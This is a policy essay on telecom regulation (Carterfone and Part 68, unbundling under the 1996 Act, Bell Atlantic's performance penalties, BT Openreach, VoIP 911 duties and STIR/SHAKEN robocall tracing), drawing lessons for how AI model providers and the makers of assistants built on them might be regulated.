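Lawrence published his essay in a personal capacity in February 2024, while he was policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He compares a foundation model to a telephone network because both are expensive to build but relatively cheap to use, and both reach people through products that other companies can make more cheaply. He warns that model developers could hold back independent applications through app stores and restrictive licences, much as AT&T held back equipment makers. Standard interfaces, like the standard telephone jack, might help prevent this.

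He also argues that a market with many competitors can still be secure, citing the three largest US mobile networks, which together answer thousands of law enforcement requests a day. This is good evidence that competing companies can help the police find out what someone did, but weaker evidence that they can prevent harm, which is the purpose of a model's refusals.

Lawrence calls the analogy "highly imperfect" and names four main differences:

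- **Content.** A telephone network passively carries what people say, but a model produces the answer itself.
- **Speed.** OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, whereas telephone networks get a major upgrade once or twice a decade.
- **Growth.** A telephone network becomes more useful as more people join it. A model can improve by learning from its use, which attracts more users.
- **Reward.** Both people on a call benefit from it, but the people whose writing trained a model may get nothing.

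Almost ten years passed between the Carterfone decision and the last of the main Part 68 orders, and AT&T's supposedly provisional terms applied for most of that time. AI models change faster than telephone equipment did, so if a regulator took that long over AI, the models it had studied would be obsolete before its rules took effect. Until then, the providers' own terms would apply.

### Where the comparison breaks down

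The difference in content weakens the analogy more. The electrical harms in Part 68 started in the customer's device and travelled into the network, so a laboratory could test a telephone without the network. An assistant's harmful answers usually start in the model, the equivalent of the network, and travel out to the user. Testing only the assistant maker's software would miss many of them, and testing only the model would miss those that depend on context. Kumma's answers about knives, for example, were dangerous because of who was likely to be asking, whereas seventy volts is the same on any telephone line.

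Part 68's definition of harm also excluded poor service to the device's own user, who is the person an AI assistant is most likely to hurt. The exclusion made sense for an adult who chose a muffled call in return for privacy. But under the same definition, Kumma's sexual role play would not have counted as harm, because only the child holding the bear would have heard it.

Engineers could also turn the total noise a network could tolerate into a limit for each telephone, because the signals added up in a predictable way. Nobody knows how to turn a tolerable number of harmful conversations into a limit on one assistant's system prompt. A regulator could set a maximum failure rate instead, but a pass would cover only the kinds of question the testers asked. The pass might also become outdated, because a provider can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, whereas a registered telephone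 stayed the same until someone modified it.

Some problems with assistants resemble the electrical problems with telephone equipment because they can be measured or tested. If an assistant's requests slow the service for a provider's other customers, the provider can measure the traffic at its API and cap it. A tester can check whether an assistant asks before spending money, or whether a crisis number in the model's reply reaches the user. A registration system could cover requirements like these, even though it could not list every answer an assistant should refuse to give.

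The FCC's reasoning about control applies more widely than its technical limits do. When AT&T asked it to reconsider the Carterfone decision, the FCC rejected the argument that AT&T's inability to control outside equipment was enough to degrade the service. A model provider would make a similar argument if it banned a rival's assistant merely because it could not see how the assistant worked. But because the model writes the answers, a provider has a stronger case than AT&T had for setting conditions before any harm occurs, provided its own assistant has to meet them too.

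## Unbundled telephone lines, interconnection disputes and degraded service

Registration let customers plug other companies' telephones into the network, but a rival that wanted to sell telephone service still needed a wire into every home. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local telephone companies rent those wires to rivals. The local companies could still give their rivals poor service, which was a subtler problem for regulators than exclusion.

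Since its breakup, AT&T had itself needed access to local networks that other companies owned. In New York, the owner was NYNEX, which merged into Bell Atlantic in 1997. Bell Atlantic became Verizon after another merger in 2000.

### What local telephone companies owed their rivals

Section 251 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* (2015), starts with a duty on every telecommunications carrier to interconnect, which means linking its network with others so that their customers can call one another. Local telephone companies must also let customers keep their numbers when they switch, and give competitors access to their poles and ducts. The heaviest duties fall on the incumbent, the established company that owns the local network:

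- **Interconnection.** It must connect rivals at any technically feasible point, with quality at least equal to what it provides to itself.
- **Unbundling.** It must rent out separate parts of its network on just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, in a form that lets rivals combine them.
- **Resale.** It must sell rivals its retail services at wholesale prices.
- **Collocation.** It must give rivals room for their equipment in its buildings, unless it can show the state regulator that this is impractical.
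- **Notice.** It must give reasonable public notice of changes that affect how other networks work with its own.

Rivals most needed the local loop, the wire between a customer and the telephone exchange. They could also rent a loop together with switching and shared transmission, which let them sell telephone service without owning any of the network. Most rivals in New York reached homes and small businesses this way.

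Congress limited rivals' access rights under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. When the FCC decided what incumbents had to unbundle, it had to consider whether a rival's service would suffer without a part and, for proprietary parts, whether access was necessary. Small rural companies were exempt until a state regulator found that a rival's request was feasible and not too burdensome. Even so, the Act gave rivals far stronger rights of access than the EU AI Act gives assistant makers.

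### From a request to a federal court

Section 252 sets a timetable for companies that cannot agree on terms.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The rival asks for access, and both companies must negotiate in good faith | The clock starts |
| Either company asks the state regulator to arbitrate | Between the 135th and 160th day |
| The other company responds | Within 25 days of that petition |
| The state regulator decides the open issues | Within nine months of the original request |
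| The state regulator approves or rejects the arbitrated agreement | Within 30 days of receiving it, or it takes effect automatically |
| A company that objects to the result sues | In federal court, since state courts have no jurisdiction |

A rival that made its request on 1 January could therefore seek arbitration from the middle of May and expect a decision by 1 October. An incumbent could not prevent a decision by withholding information, because the state regulator could decide on the best information available. If the regulator failed to act, the FCC would take over the case. The U.S. Code also requires prices for interconnection and unbundled parts to be based on cost, though they may include a reasonable profit.

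The state publishes each approved agreement, and the incumbent must offer the same terms to any other carrier that asks. A small company could therefore adopt terms that AT&T had paid its lawyers to win.

AT&T went through this process in New York, as the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) recounts. It could not agree on terms with the incumbent, so the open issues went to arbitration, and New York's Public Service Commission approved the agreement in 1997. The contract gave AT&T access, but AT&T still depended on a competitor to carry out every order.

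### When bad service pays

Economists call it quality degradation when a company supplies its rivals with a slower, later or worse input than its own retail arm receives. Whether this is profitable depends on where the rivals' unhappy customers go.

Suppose an incumbent earns $15 a month on each of its own retail customers and $4 a month on each line it rents to a rival. Bad service drives one of the rival's customers away, so the incumbent loses the $4. If half of such customers move to the incumbent and the rest choose a cable company, its average gain is:

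0.5 × $15 − $4 = $3.50 a month

A penalty of $5 for each customer lost this way would turn the gain into a loss of $1.50. Without a penalty, degrading service is profitable whenever more than about 27% of the departing customers move to the incumbent, since $4 is about 27% of $15.

The wholesale margin matters just as much. If a regulator cut the wholesale price until the incumbent earned nothing on a rented line, its gain from driving a customer away from a rival would rise to $7.50. If the incumbent earned $10 on the line, driving the customer away would lose it $2.50. Cost-based prices therefore helped rivals enter the market but gave incumbents less reason to treat them well. Randolph Beard, David Kaserman and John Mayo studied this side effect in 2001, using a model of a dominant supplier that also competes with its customers.

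The penalty also has to be likely. If the regulator detects only half of the cases, a $5 penalty costs the incumbent $2.50 on average and leaves it with a gain of $1. Regulators usually penalise late orders, because these are easier to count than lost customers. If one late order in ten loses the rival a customer, a penalty of just over 35 cents on every late order would be enough.

Economists disagreed about how often a supplier would profit from degrading its rivals' service. In 1998 Nicholas Economides modelled a monopoly supplier with a retail subsidiary and found that it would keep worsening its rivals' supply until they left the market. David Sibley and Dennis Weisman, writing the same year, were less pessimistic about a supplier just entering the retail market, because it has much wholesale revenue to lose and attracts few of the customers it drives away from rivals. David Mandy's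 2000 article, subtitled "Only the Data Know Whether Sabotage Pays", compared the competing models and traced the disagreement to their assumptions about wholesale margins, the efficiency of the supplier's retail arm and the strength of retail competition.

Bell Atlantic was still by far the largest retailer of local telephone service, so many customers who left its rivals would probably have gone back to it. An incumbent can also win customers without sabotaging anything. If it merely postpones repairs to a system that only its rivals use, it saves money as well, and an outsider will struggle to tell the delay from ordinary incompetence. A model provider with its own assistant could face the same temptation.

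### How New York tested Bell Atlantic's service

The Act also rewarded the local companies that had once belonged to AT&T for opening their local networks. They could sell long-distance service in their own regions only after showing, state by state, that they had met a checklist of 14 requirements. Bell Atlantic applied for New York on 29 September 1999, and the FCC granted the first approval under the Act that December in *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999).

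Bell Atlantic had to show that it more likely than not met every requirement, including those nobody disputed. Once it had made an initial case, its opponents had to answer with evidence, and a few isolated complaints were not enough.

The FCC applied two tests of equal treatment. When Bell Atlantic did the same job for its own retail customers, it had to serve rivals in "substantially the same time and manner". When it had no comparable retail task, its service had to give an efficient rival "a meaningful opportunity to compete". The FCC meant the second test to be as strict as the first, but someone had to decide how good the service needed to be to meet it.

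New York's regulator had spent more than two years preparing the evidence. It had the accounting firm KPMG pose as a rival telephone company and send orders through Bell Atlantic's systems, using software built by Hewlett-Packard. KPMG found many faults, which Bell Atlantic corrected before a second round of tests. The regulator also worked with Bell Atlantic and its rivals to define what Bell Atlantic would measure, and checked that Bell Atlantic's reports followed those definitions.

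Some of the results were direct measures of degradation. One covered trunk groups, the bundles of circuits that carry calls between exchanges. When a group is too small, callers cannot get through.

| Month in 1999 | Rivals' trunk groups with blocked calls | Bell Atlantic's own trunk groups with blocked calls |
|---|---|---|
| June | 1.72% | 2.55% |
| July | 1.70% | 2.04% |
| August | 1.13% | 1.53% |

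Rivals did slightly better on this measure in all three months. Bell Atlantic also missed fewer appointments to install new loops for rivals than for its own customers, according to the FCC. When a customer moved to a rival and kept the same wire, Bell Atlantic switched the line over on time in at least 90% of cases, and no more than 5% of the moves interrupted service.

These figures are evidence against degradation, but they come from a period when Bell Atlantic had an unusually strong reason to behave well. The trunk groups also differed, since the rivals' groups linked two companies' networks while Bell Atlantic's carried several types of traffic within its own network.

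The US Justice Department was less satisfied, and thought that the ordering systems and access to local loops were still important obstacles to competition. It advised the FCC to either refuse the application or make Bell Atlantic fix specified problems before selling long-distance service. The FCC concluded that Bell Atlantic already met the requirements, and the company began selling the service on 5 January 2000.

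### Payments that rivals did not have to sue for

Approval removed Bell Atlantic's main incentive to serve rivals well, so New York had prepared another. Bell Atlantic had to report 152 measures every month on work such as ordering, installation, repair and billing. Of these, 122 had standards, and if Bell Atlantic missed them, a formula gave the affected rivals credits on their bills. The rivals did not have to go to court or prove that Bell Atlantic had meant to harm them.

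Bell Atlantic could lose up to $269 million a year under the plan, or 36% of the $743 million that the FCC used as an estimate of the company's 1998 profit from local service in New York. The $269 million was made up of $75 million for overall performance, another $75 million if that performance was bad enough to double the credits, $75 million for the most critical measures, $34 million for special provisions, and $10 million for how the company handled changes to its systems.

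Rivals thought this was too little. The long-distance company MCI WorldCom calculated that Bell Atlantic could gain more than $600 million a year from poor service. New York's attorney general said penalties should exceed the cost of compliance, and proposed $495 million as that cost. New York's regulator called a similar MCI study flawed. The FCC did not choose between the estimates, because Bell Atlantic also faced federal penalties, antitrust suits and damages under 32 of its contracts with rivals.

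The objection to a cap is stronger than this reply suggests. Suppose the incumbent in the earlier example pays $5 for each customer it drives away, up to $500,000 a month. It reaches the cap at 100,000 customers. Because it gains $3.50 from each customer, its total gain exceeds the capped payment once it has driven away about 143,000 in a month. A capped payment therefore deters small amounts of bad service better than large amounts, and the other penalties have to deter the worst cases.

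The plan could at least change with experience. New York's regulator kept the power to move money between categories if Bell Atlantic neglected one of them. Seven years later, Verizon's *New York Performance Assurance Plan* (2006) still provided for annual reviews, data audits and bill credits.

### The orders that went missing

The system faced a serious test within weeks. When a rival won a customer, it sent Bell Atlantic an electronic order. Bell Atlantic was supposed to acknowledge the order, confirm or reject it, report that the work was finished, and then report that its billing records had changed. Until that last notice arrived, the rival could not safely bill the customer, because Bell Atlantic might still be doing so.

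Many of these notices never came, and Bell Atlantic could not find some orders at all. According to the company's own figures in the FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000), rivals complained about 33,000 orders in November 1999, 60,000 in December, more than 86,000 in January and another 48,000 in the first 11 days of February.

The timing does not show whether Bell Atlantic did this deliberately. Complaints kept rising after it won approval, as they would if the company had stopped trying. But they had already nearly doubled between November and December, and for most of that time the application was still pending and a scandal could have ruined it. Bell Atlantic (2000) blamed software faults and said it had since added capacity and written new software. It also said competitors had already won more than 1.5 million local lines in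 New York. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to drive them out, although neglect could still have slowed their growth.

Comparisons with retail service could not have detected the failure, because Bell Atlantic did not send such notices to its own sales staff. The regulators therefore had to set a fixed standard, which they did in a settlement that the FCC adopted on 9 March 2000.

The settlement required weekly reports on three new measures, each with a limit of three business days:

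- how many complaints about missing notices Bell Atlantic had resolved;
- how many orders it had confirmed or rejected;
- how many finished orders had reached the billing stage, with a notice to the rival.

A company officer had to swear to the results, and Bell Atlantic had to publish them on its website. If the average of the three fell below 90% for two weeks in a row, the company would owe the US Treasury $4 million. A third week would cost another $8 million and a fourth another $12 million. It could avoid a payment by not signing up new long-distance customers until its performance had recovered. Because the test used an average, Bell Atlantic could score 70% on one of the three and still pass if it scored 100% on the other two, but it could not end the settlement with a score that low on any of them.

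Bell Atlantic also paid the Treasury $3 million and gave its rivals $10 million in credits. The total was about 5% of the annual maximum under New York's plan and less than 2% of the company's estimated local profit. Complaints through 23 February covered about 274,000 orders, so the credits averaged roughly $37 per order, if no order was counted twice. Whether that is a large sum depends on how many of the delays led a rival to lose its customer.

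FCC Commissioner Gloria Tristani dissented. She wanted Bell Atlantic to show why the FCC should not stop it from taking on new long-distance customers. This would have put the burden of proof back on the company, where it had been before the FCC approved its application. The FCC had said when it approved the application that a systemic failure to send these notices would justify a finding of noncompliance. The settlement resolved the matter faster, but it contained no finding that Bell Atlantic had broken the law, and the company denied that it had.

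Service improved while the settlement was in force. The FCC ended the settlement in June 2000 after Bell Atlantic met its targets, and New York lifted its own extra reporting requirements the following month.

### Why the Supreme Court left the problem to regulators

The day after the settlement, the Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, a Manhattan law firm that bought its local phone service from AT&T, sued Bell Atlantic on behalf of customers of AT&T and other rivals. The firm argued that Bell Atlantic had filled rivals' orders late, or not at all, to discourage its own customers from leaving. The complaint's only example was the failure that the regulators had just dealt with. The firm sought damages under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

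A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived the antitrust claim. In January 2004 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the claim should fail. Three of them decided only that the wrong party had sued, because AT&T was the direct victim and any harm to its customers followed from the harm to AT&T.

The other six justices went further and held that violating the 1996 Act's sharing duties does not by itself violate antitrust law, which generally lets a company choose whom it deals with. The main precedent for an exception concerned ski resorts in Aspen. The owner of three mountains had sold a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth for years, then stopped and refused to sell its rival tickets even at full retail price. Giving up sales that had presumably been profitable suggested that it wanted to destroy the rival. Verizon had never voluntarily rented out parts of its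 network, so the justices could infer little about its motive from its poor service. It also did not sell those parts to the public. This part of the ruling would be less helpful to a model provider that already sells access to anyone with a credit card.

The U.S. Supreme Court also relied on the regulators' response, which it called "an effective steward of the antitrust function". It doubted that judges could supervise thousands of technical disputes about orders, and worried that they would mistake ordinary faults for illegal exclusion. The majority wrote that the FCC had concluded that Verizon had breached its duties, but the settlement expressly says that it makes no such finding. The Court added that New York's regulator had separately found a violation of the performance plan.

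The reasoning about regulators is persuasive for New York telephones because the regulators there had detailed measures, automatic payments and daily reports. It is much less persuasive for an industry that has none of these. The majority acknowledged that antitrust law is worth its disadvantages where no regulation does the same job. Even the telephone regime did not compensate customers such as the Trinko firm, because the $10 million went to the rival companies.

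### BT and equivalence of inputs

Britain tried to make discrimination harder to carry out. BT, the former state telephone monopoly, owned most of the lines into British homes and sold telephone and broadband service over them. In 2005 the communications regulator, Ofcom, was considering a referral to the competition authorities that could have led to BT's breakup. BT offered legally binding undertakings instead, and Ofcom accepted them that September.

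BT put its local network into a separate division, Openreach, with its own management. It also promised "equivalence of inputs" for important wholesale products, meaning that rivals would get the same product as BT's own retail arm, at the same price, on the same timescale and through the same ordering systems. A board with a majority of independent members monitored whether BT kept its promises.

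New York's regulator had compared the results of two processes, one for rivals and one for Bell Atlantic's own customers. Under equivalence of inputs, both use the same process. If BT's ordering system had lost 86,000 orders in a month, some of them would have been BT's own, and its retail managers would have demanded a repair.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose degraded service drives away four of the rivals' customers, which earns the incumbent $14 a month. If the same faults also make one of its own customers leave for a cable company, the incumbent loses $15 a month, so degrading service is no longer profitable even without a penalty.

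Most of the burden of this remedy came at the start. BT had to move its own retail business onto systems designed for its rivals as well, and Ofcom had to agree to change the undertakings when parts of that work ran late. The remedy also gave Ofcom less need to prove discrimination case by case. Competition on BT's lines grew quickly. Rivals had taken over only a few hundred thousand lines by the end of 2005, and several million by the end of the decade. Lower wholesale prices and rising demand for broadband also contributed, so the undertakings do not explain all of this growth.

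A supplier can treat all its customers equally and still give them bad service. Requiring equal treatment also deters bad service less when rivals depend on a product more than the supplier's own retail arm does. Ofcom's largest case against Openreach involved high-speed Ethernet lines, which other telecommunications companies bought to serve businesses and connect mobile masts.

Openreach normally had to install these lines within 30 working days or pay compensation. Its contracts let it assume the customer's consent to a later date when the delay was outside its control. Ofcom found that between January 2013 and December 2014 Openreach had misused this exception, often applying it after the fact, and so had underpaid its customers. Openreach did the work, recorded the reasons for delay and decided whether the exception applied, so its customers found it hard to check any of this.

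In March 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million, after a 30% discount because BT had admitted the breach and settled. BT also agreed to compensate the affected companies in full, at an estimated cost of £300 million. Most of that was money BT should have paid already, so the fine was most of the actual punishment. Automatic compensation for delay works only if someone other than the supplier can check the dates and the supplier's reasons for the delay.

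That same month BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, most of whose directors would be independent. About 30,000 staff later transferred to it. Openreach must consult BT's rivals as well as BT about its investment plans, and can keep what the rivals say confidential from the rest of the group. BT still owns Openreach, and BT's shareholders still profit when a customer moves from a rival to BT's retail arm. Legal separation makes it harder for managers to act on that incentive but does not remove it. Ofcom could have sought a full sale, but that would have taken longer and raised difficult questions about BT's large pension scheme.

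Ofcom also sets minimum standards, so that Openreach cannot satisfy it by treating everyone equally badly. The rules it adopted in 2018 were to reach these levels by 2020–21:

- repair 88% of faults within one or two working days, depending on the service;
- offer an appointment within ten working days for 90% of new lines that need an engineer;
- complete 95% of installations on the agreed date.

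Ofcom resets such targets every few years and has shifted its attention from copper lines to fibre, so the current standards differ from these. Openreach must publish its results, and Ofcom can act on a missed target even if no rival has shown discrimination.

A similar rule for AI would require a model provider to give its own assistant the same models, filters and notice of changes as its rivals' assistants. The rule would prohibit filters imposed only on competitors. But while a telephone line should work the same way for every customer, a toy bear and a legal research assistant need to refuse different requests, so treating them identically could make one of them unsafe. The provider would need to be able to treat products differently when their users or risks differ, and someone would have to check its reasons, which Openreach's customers could not do with Openreach.

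### Whether unbundling reduced investment

Incumbents argued that forced sharing would discourage them from building better networks. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a new network that has an even chance of bringing in $160 million or $60 million. The average is $110 million, so the project is worth the risk. Now suppose that if the network succeeds, rivals can rent it at a regulated price that holds the company's revenue down to $110 million. If it fails, rivals don't rent it and the company bears the whole loss. The average falls to $85 million, which is less than the network costs, so the company doesn't build it.

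Rivals may also build less of their own networks because they can rent lines cheaply. The majority in *Trinko* shared both concerns, writing that forced sharing may reduce the incentive of "the monopolist, the rival, or both" to invest.

Supporters of unbundling replied that the problem was the price, not the duty to share. If the regulator allowed the successful network in the example to bring in $145 million, the average would be $102.5 million and the company would still build. They also argued that rivals need to rent before they can build. A new company can win customers on rented lines, then install its own equipment in the exchange, and finally lay its own cables where it has enough customers to pay for them. The economist Martin Cave called this the ladder of investment.

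The evidence doesn't clearly favor either side. Robert Crandall, Allan Ingraham and Hal Singer found in 2004 that American rivals relied less on their own networks in states where renting from the incumbent was cheaper, which is evidence against the ladder theory. In a 2012 study of more than 70 telecommunications companies in 20 European countries, Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller found that stronger access rules were associated with less investment by incumbents and by individual entrants, although total investment by entrants rose because there were more of them.

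A 2015 study of British broadband by Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven found that the arrival of rivals on BT's unbundled lines did little to increase the number of people with broadband once the market had matured, but it did raise connection speeds. Investment by a network's owner is therefore an incomplete measure, because rivals can improve a service with their own equipment while still renting the wire.

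Regulators eventually treated old and new networks differently. In 2003 the FCC exempted most new fibre lines to homes from unbundling. After losing in court in 2004, it also ended incumbents' duty to rent out switching for homes and small businesses. This ended the complete package that rivals had used in New York, but incumbents still had to rent out ordinary copper loops. Ofcom kept more of its access rules but made it easier for rivals to run their own fibre through BT's ducts and along its poles, so that they could depend less on Openreach's service.

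## Emergency calls, robocalls and duties along a chain of companies

By 2004 a company could sell telephone service without renting an incumbent's line, because internet telephony, or VoIP (voice over internet protocol), carried calls over the customer's existing broadband connection. But when a customer dialled 911, the US emergency number, that company often owned neither the connection nor the network that led to the dispatcher.

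### Emergency calls that reached a recording

In February 2005 two men shot the parents of a 17-year-old in Houston. She dialled 911 through Vonage, the largest American VoIP company, but heard only a recording saying the call could not go through (UPI, 2005). Texas sued Vonage the next month for misrepresenting its emergency service. Vonage maintained that it told customers enough about the service's limits, according to JURIST's *Texas sues Vonage over 911 problems* (2005). In May The Register (2005) reported that a Florida mother had called 911 because her three-month-old daughter had stopped breathing, and had reached a message saying the sheriff's office was closed. She ran to a neighbour's phone, but the baby died.

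An ordinary 911 call passes through a selective router, a switch that sends it over reserved lines to the emergency centre serving the caller's location. VoIP customers could use the service wherever they found broadband and could choose an area code from anywhere in the country, but these routers could not recognise area codes from outside their area. VoIP companies therefore sent 911 calls to emergency centres' administrative lines, which were not staffed for emergencies, as the D.C. Circuit's *Nuvio Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006) explains.

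The FCC had avoided regulating VoIP for fear of hindering a new industry. In May 2005 it changed course and made the company that sold the service responsible for the emergency call. The FCC's *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) covered any VoIP service that could both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them, because its customers would reasonably expect 911 to work. By 28 November, each company had to:

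- record the customer's address before service began, and let the customer update it at will;
- send every 911 call over the dedicated emergency network to the centre serving that address, along with the address and a number for calling back, if the centre could use them;
- include 911 in every subscription, with no way to opt out;
- warn customers about any remaining limits and keep proof that they had understood.

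The FCC required VoIP companies to find out what information each emergency centre could receive, since the centres could not be expected to keep track of every one. It did not require the companies to detect a caller's location automatically, because the technology could not yet do so reliably.

### A duty that depended on competitors

To meet the deadline, VoIP companies needed selective routers and lines that mostly belonged to incumbent phone companies. The FCC acknowledged this dependence but only "strongly" encouraged everyone to cooperate. Incumbents already had to open their 911 facilities to telecommunications carriers, but the FCC had not decided whether VoIP companies were telecommunications carriers. A VoIP company could negotiate with the incumbent or go through a carrier that already had access.

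Nuvio and four other VoIP companies sued, complaining that they had a duty to connect but the incumbents had no duty to let them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in December 2006. Vonage had already arranged to use a service from Intrado throughout Verizon's 28-state territory, so the deadline looked achievable. Despite some evidence that a few incumbents had not cooperated, the judges accepted the FCC's prediction that most would. Judge Brett Kavanaugh added that the FCC could have banned companies from selling voice service without adequate 911, even if they could not feasibly meet the deadline.

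The VoIP companies had a stronger complaint than the ruling suggests. The FCC let them keep existing customers after the deadline but discouraged them from marketing in areas where their 911 service did not work. Urgent Communications' *Federal court denies VoIP 911 stay request* reports that Nuvio's chief executive called this very damaging, because the incumbents that typically owned the routers competed for the same customers. An incumbent that was slow to provide access could therefore keep a rival out of a city, and the rival, not the incumbent, would be breaking the safety rule.

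The Senate Commerce Committee's *IP-Enabled Voice Communications and Public Safety Act of 2005* (2005) recorded the same concern and proposed a right of access. The Congressional Budget Office expected access to cost the facilities' owners very little, since the large owners had most of the necessary equipment. Congress did not create the right until July 2008, three years after the FCC had imposed the duty.

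The U.S. Congress' *New and Emerging Technologies 911 Improvement Act of 2008* (2008) requires VoIP companies to provide 911 service and lets them use the necessary facilities, solely for that purpose, on the same rates, terms and conditions as mobile phone companies. Regulators could use the mobile companies' existing terms as a benchmark, so they did not have to design a new price system. The law also gave VoIP companies the same protection from 911 lawsuits that other telephone companies had, which the FCC had declined to grant them in 2005.

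Because VoIP companies received a right to connect along with their safety duty, incumbents could no longer use that duty as leverage against them. A VoIP company also had to use this right before it could blame the incumbent for a failed call.

The FCC divided wiretap duties in a similar way. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, one of several surveillance laws that Lawrence lists, requires carriers to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps. In 2005 the FCC extended it to VoIP companies connected to the public telephone network and to companies that provide broadband over their own facilities. Each must be able to intercept the communications it handles. But a carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them.

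### Following a call from one company to the next

Robocalls, which play a recorded message to many people, involve a longer chain of companies. The company that delivers an illegal call usually has no relationship with the caller. The caller may also "spoof" the caller ID, making a false number appear on the recipient's phone.

The FCC's answer is a system of digital signatures called STIR/SHAKEN, which most large carriers had to adopt on their internet-based networks by June 2021. The first carrier attaches a signature showing how much it knows about the caller, and the last carrier checks it. A certificate from a neutral body confirms the signer's identity. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) sets out three levels:

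- **A, full.** The carrier knows the customer and has verified that the customer may use the number shown.
- **B, partial.** The carrier knows the customer but has not verified the number.
- **C, gateway.** The carrier has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad.

Suppose a caller overseas plays a fake bank message to someone in Ohio. A foreign company hands the call to an American gateway provider, which passes it to an intermediate provider. The intermediate provider passes it to the terminating provider, which is the recipient's own carrier. If the caller were in Texas, an American originating provider would take the call directly from its customer, and no gateway provider would be involved.

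| Provider | Whom it must know | What it signs or checks | What it must block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originating | Its customer | Signs the call at level A, B or C | Illegal calls from its customers, once the FCC notifies it |
| Gateway | The foreign company handing it calls | Signs unsigned calls that show a US number | Illegal calls from abroad, once the FCC notifies it |
| Intermediate | The company handing it calls | Passes signatures on, and signs calls that arrive unsigned from an originating provider | Calls from a company that the FCC has ordered others to cut off |
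| Terminating | The company handing it calls | Checks the signature | The same, and it may block other calls that look suspicious |

All four must help trace a call. The Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom runs, starts with the terminating provider and works backward, asking each company which one passed it the call. Each has 24 hours to answer. No company needs to know the whole route, but the search can stop at one that keeps poor records.

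Providers must also file a plan for preventing illegal calls in the FCC's public Robocall Mitigation Database. Other carriers must not accept calls directly from an unlisted company, so removal can put a provider out of business. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers with deficient filings. However, a carrier may never block a call to 911.

Removal can be slow when the FCC has to prove misconduct. The agency notified a provider called Belthrough of suspected illegal calls in September 2025, issued an initial decision in February 2026 and ordered its removal in March. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) reports that Belthrough had failed to report any investigation and had kept transmitting suspected scam calls that impersonated banks and internet companies. The delay gave Belthrough a fair chance to respond, but it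 also let the callers continue for several more months.

### The imitation of President Biden's voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted responsibility. According to a commissioner's statement published by the FCC, he had obtained the recording with $150, publicly available software and help from an acquaintance.

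Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which sent the calls using the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation. Life was a customer of Lingo Telecom, which put 3,978 of the calls onto the public telephone network as their originating provider. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair, who was running a campaign to get votes for Biden in the same primary. Neither she nor her husband was involved in the calls.

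Lingo signed all 3,978 calls at level A. It first told the FCC that a switch had done this inadvertently. It later said it had relied on a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box promising to identify its own customers and verify their numbers. The FCC rejected the form as a generic agreement that shifted all of this work to Life. Lingo had no evidence that Life or Kramer had the right to use the number.

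Lingo knew its customer, Life, in the ordinary sense. In the FCC settlement, *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), it also cited its earlier research on Life and 16 years of Life's calling patterns. But Life was carrying these calls for someone else, so Lingo could learn little from Life's long, clean record about who was behind them.

The Industry Traceback Group identified Lingo within ten days. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal calls and told all other American carriers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic, without liability, if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. Lingo replied the next day. The threat of blocking probably got more attention than the eventual fine, since it endangered Lingo's entire business.

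In May the FCC proposed a penalty of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified, and described the action as the first of its kind (FCC, 2024). Lingo settled in August for $1 million, about $250 for each call it had originated that day. Telecompetitor reports that Lingo also agreed to give level A only to calls from numbers it had supplied itself. According to Mintz (2024), Lingo must also use independent records to confirm the identity and line of business of each customer and of any company that sends it calls.

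A correct signature might not have stopped the calls. Level B would have made them look less trustworthy, but terminating providers do not have to block calls at that level. If Kramer had used his own number, Lingo could properly have signed calls with the same recording at level A. The FCC separately fined Kramer $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

### Whether illegal calls declined

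The evidence since 2021 is mixed. The Federal Trade Commission received about 5 million complaints about unwanted calls in the year to September 2021 and about 2 million in the year to September 2024. But the call-blocking company YouMail estimated that robocalls rose from about 50 billion in 2021 to 55 billion in 2023, then fell to about 53 billion in 2024.

Neither series measures illegal calls directly. YouMail's estimates include lawful messages such as appointment reminders, so illegal calls could have fallen while the total stayed level. Complaints could have fallen because phones now silence more unknown callers, or because people gave up reporting them. Several other measures, including lawsuits and better blocking software, began at about the same time. The signatures may have helped, but their effect can't be determined from these figures.

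In April 2026 the FCC's chairman said that some originating providers were "not doing enough to vet their customers", in a statement published by the FCC (2026). The agency had required "affirmative, effective" measures without saying exactly what a provider had to check. It voted 3–0 that month to propose more detailed rules, according to *FCC Proposes Stronger “Know Your Customer” Rules* (2026). The main proposals would require originating providers to collect and verify specified information before activating an account, check it again if warning signs appeared, and keep it for four years after the customer left, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026). In May the FCC also proposed rules on how well carriers must know the companies that send them calls.

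### What AI companies could borrow

California requires makers of companion apps to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, but a small company may depend on its model provider to recognise the danger. A right modelled on the 911 law could make this duty workable by letting the company use the provider's crisis classifier on the same terms as the provider's own chatbot, but only to meet the duty. The provider would not have to share anything else, and the app's maker could not excuse a missed referral by saying it lacked the tools.

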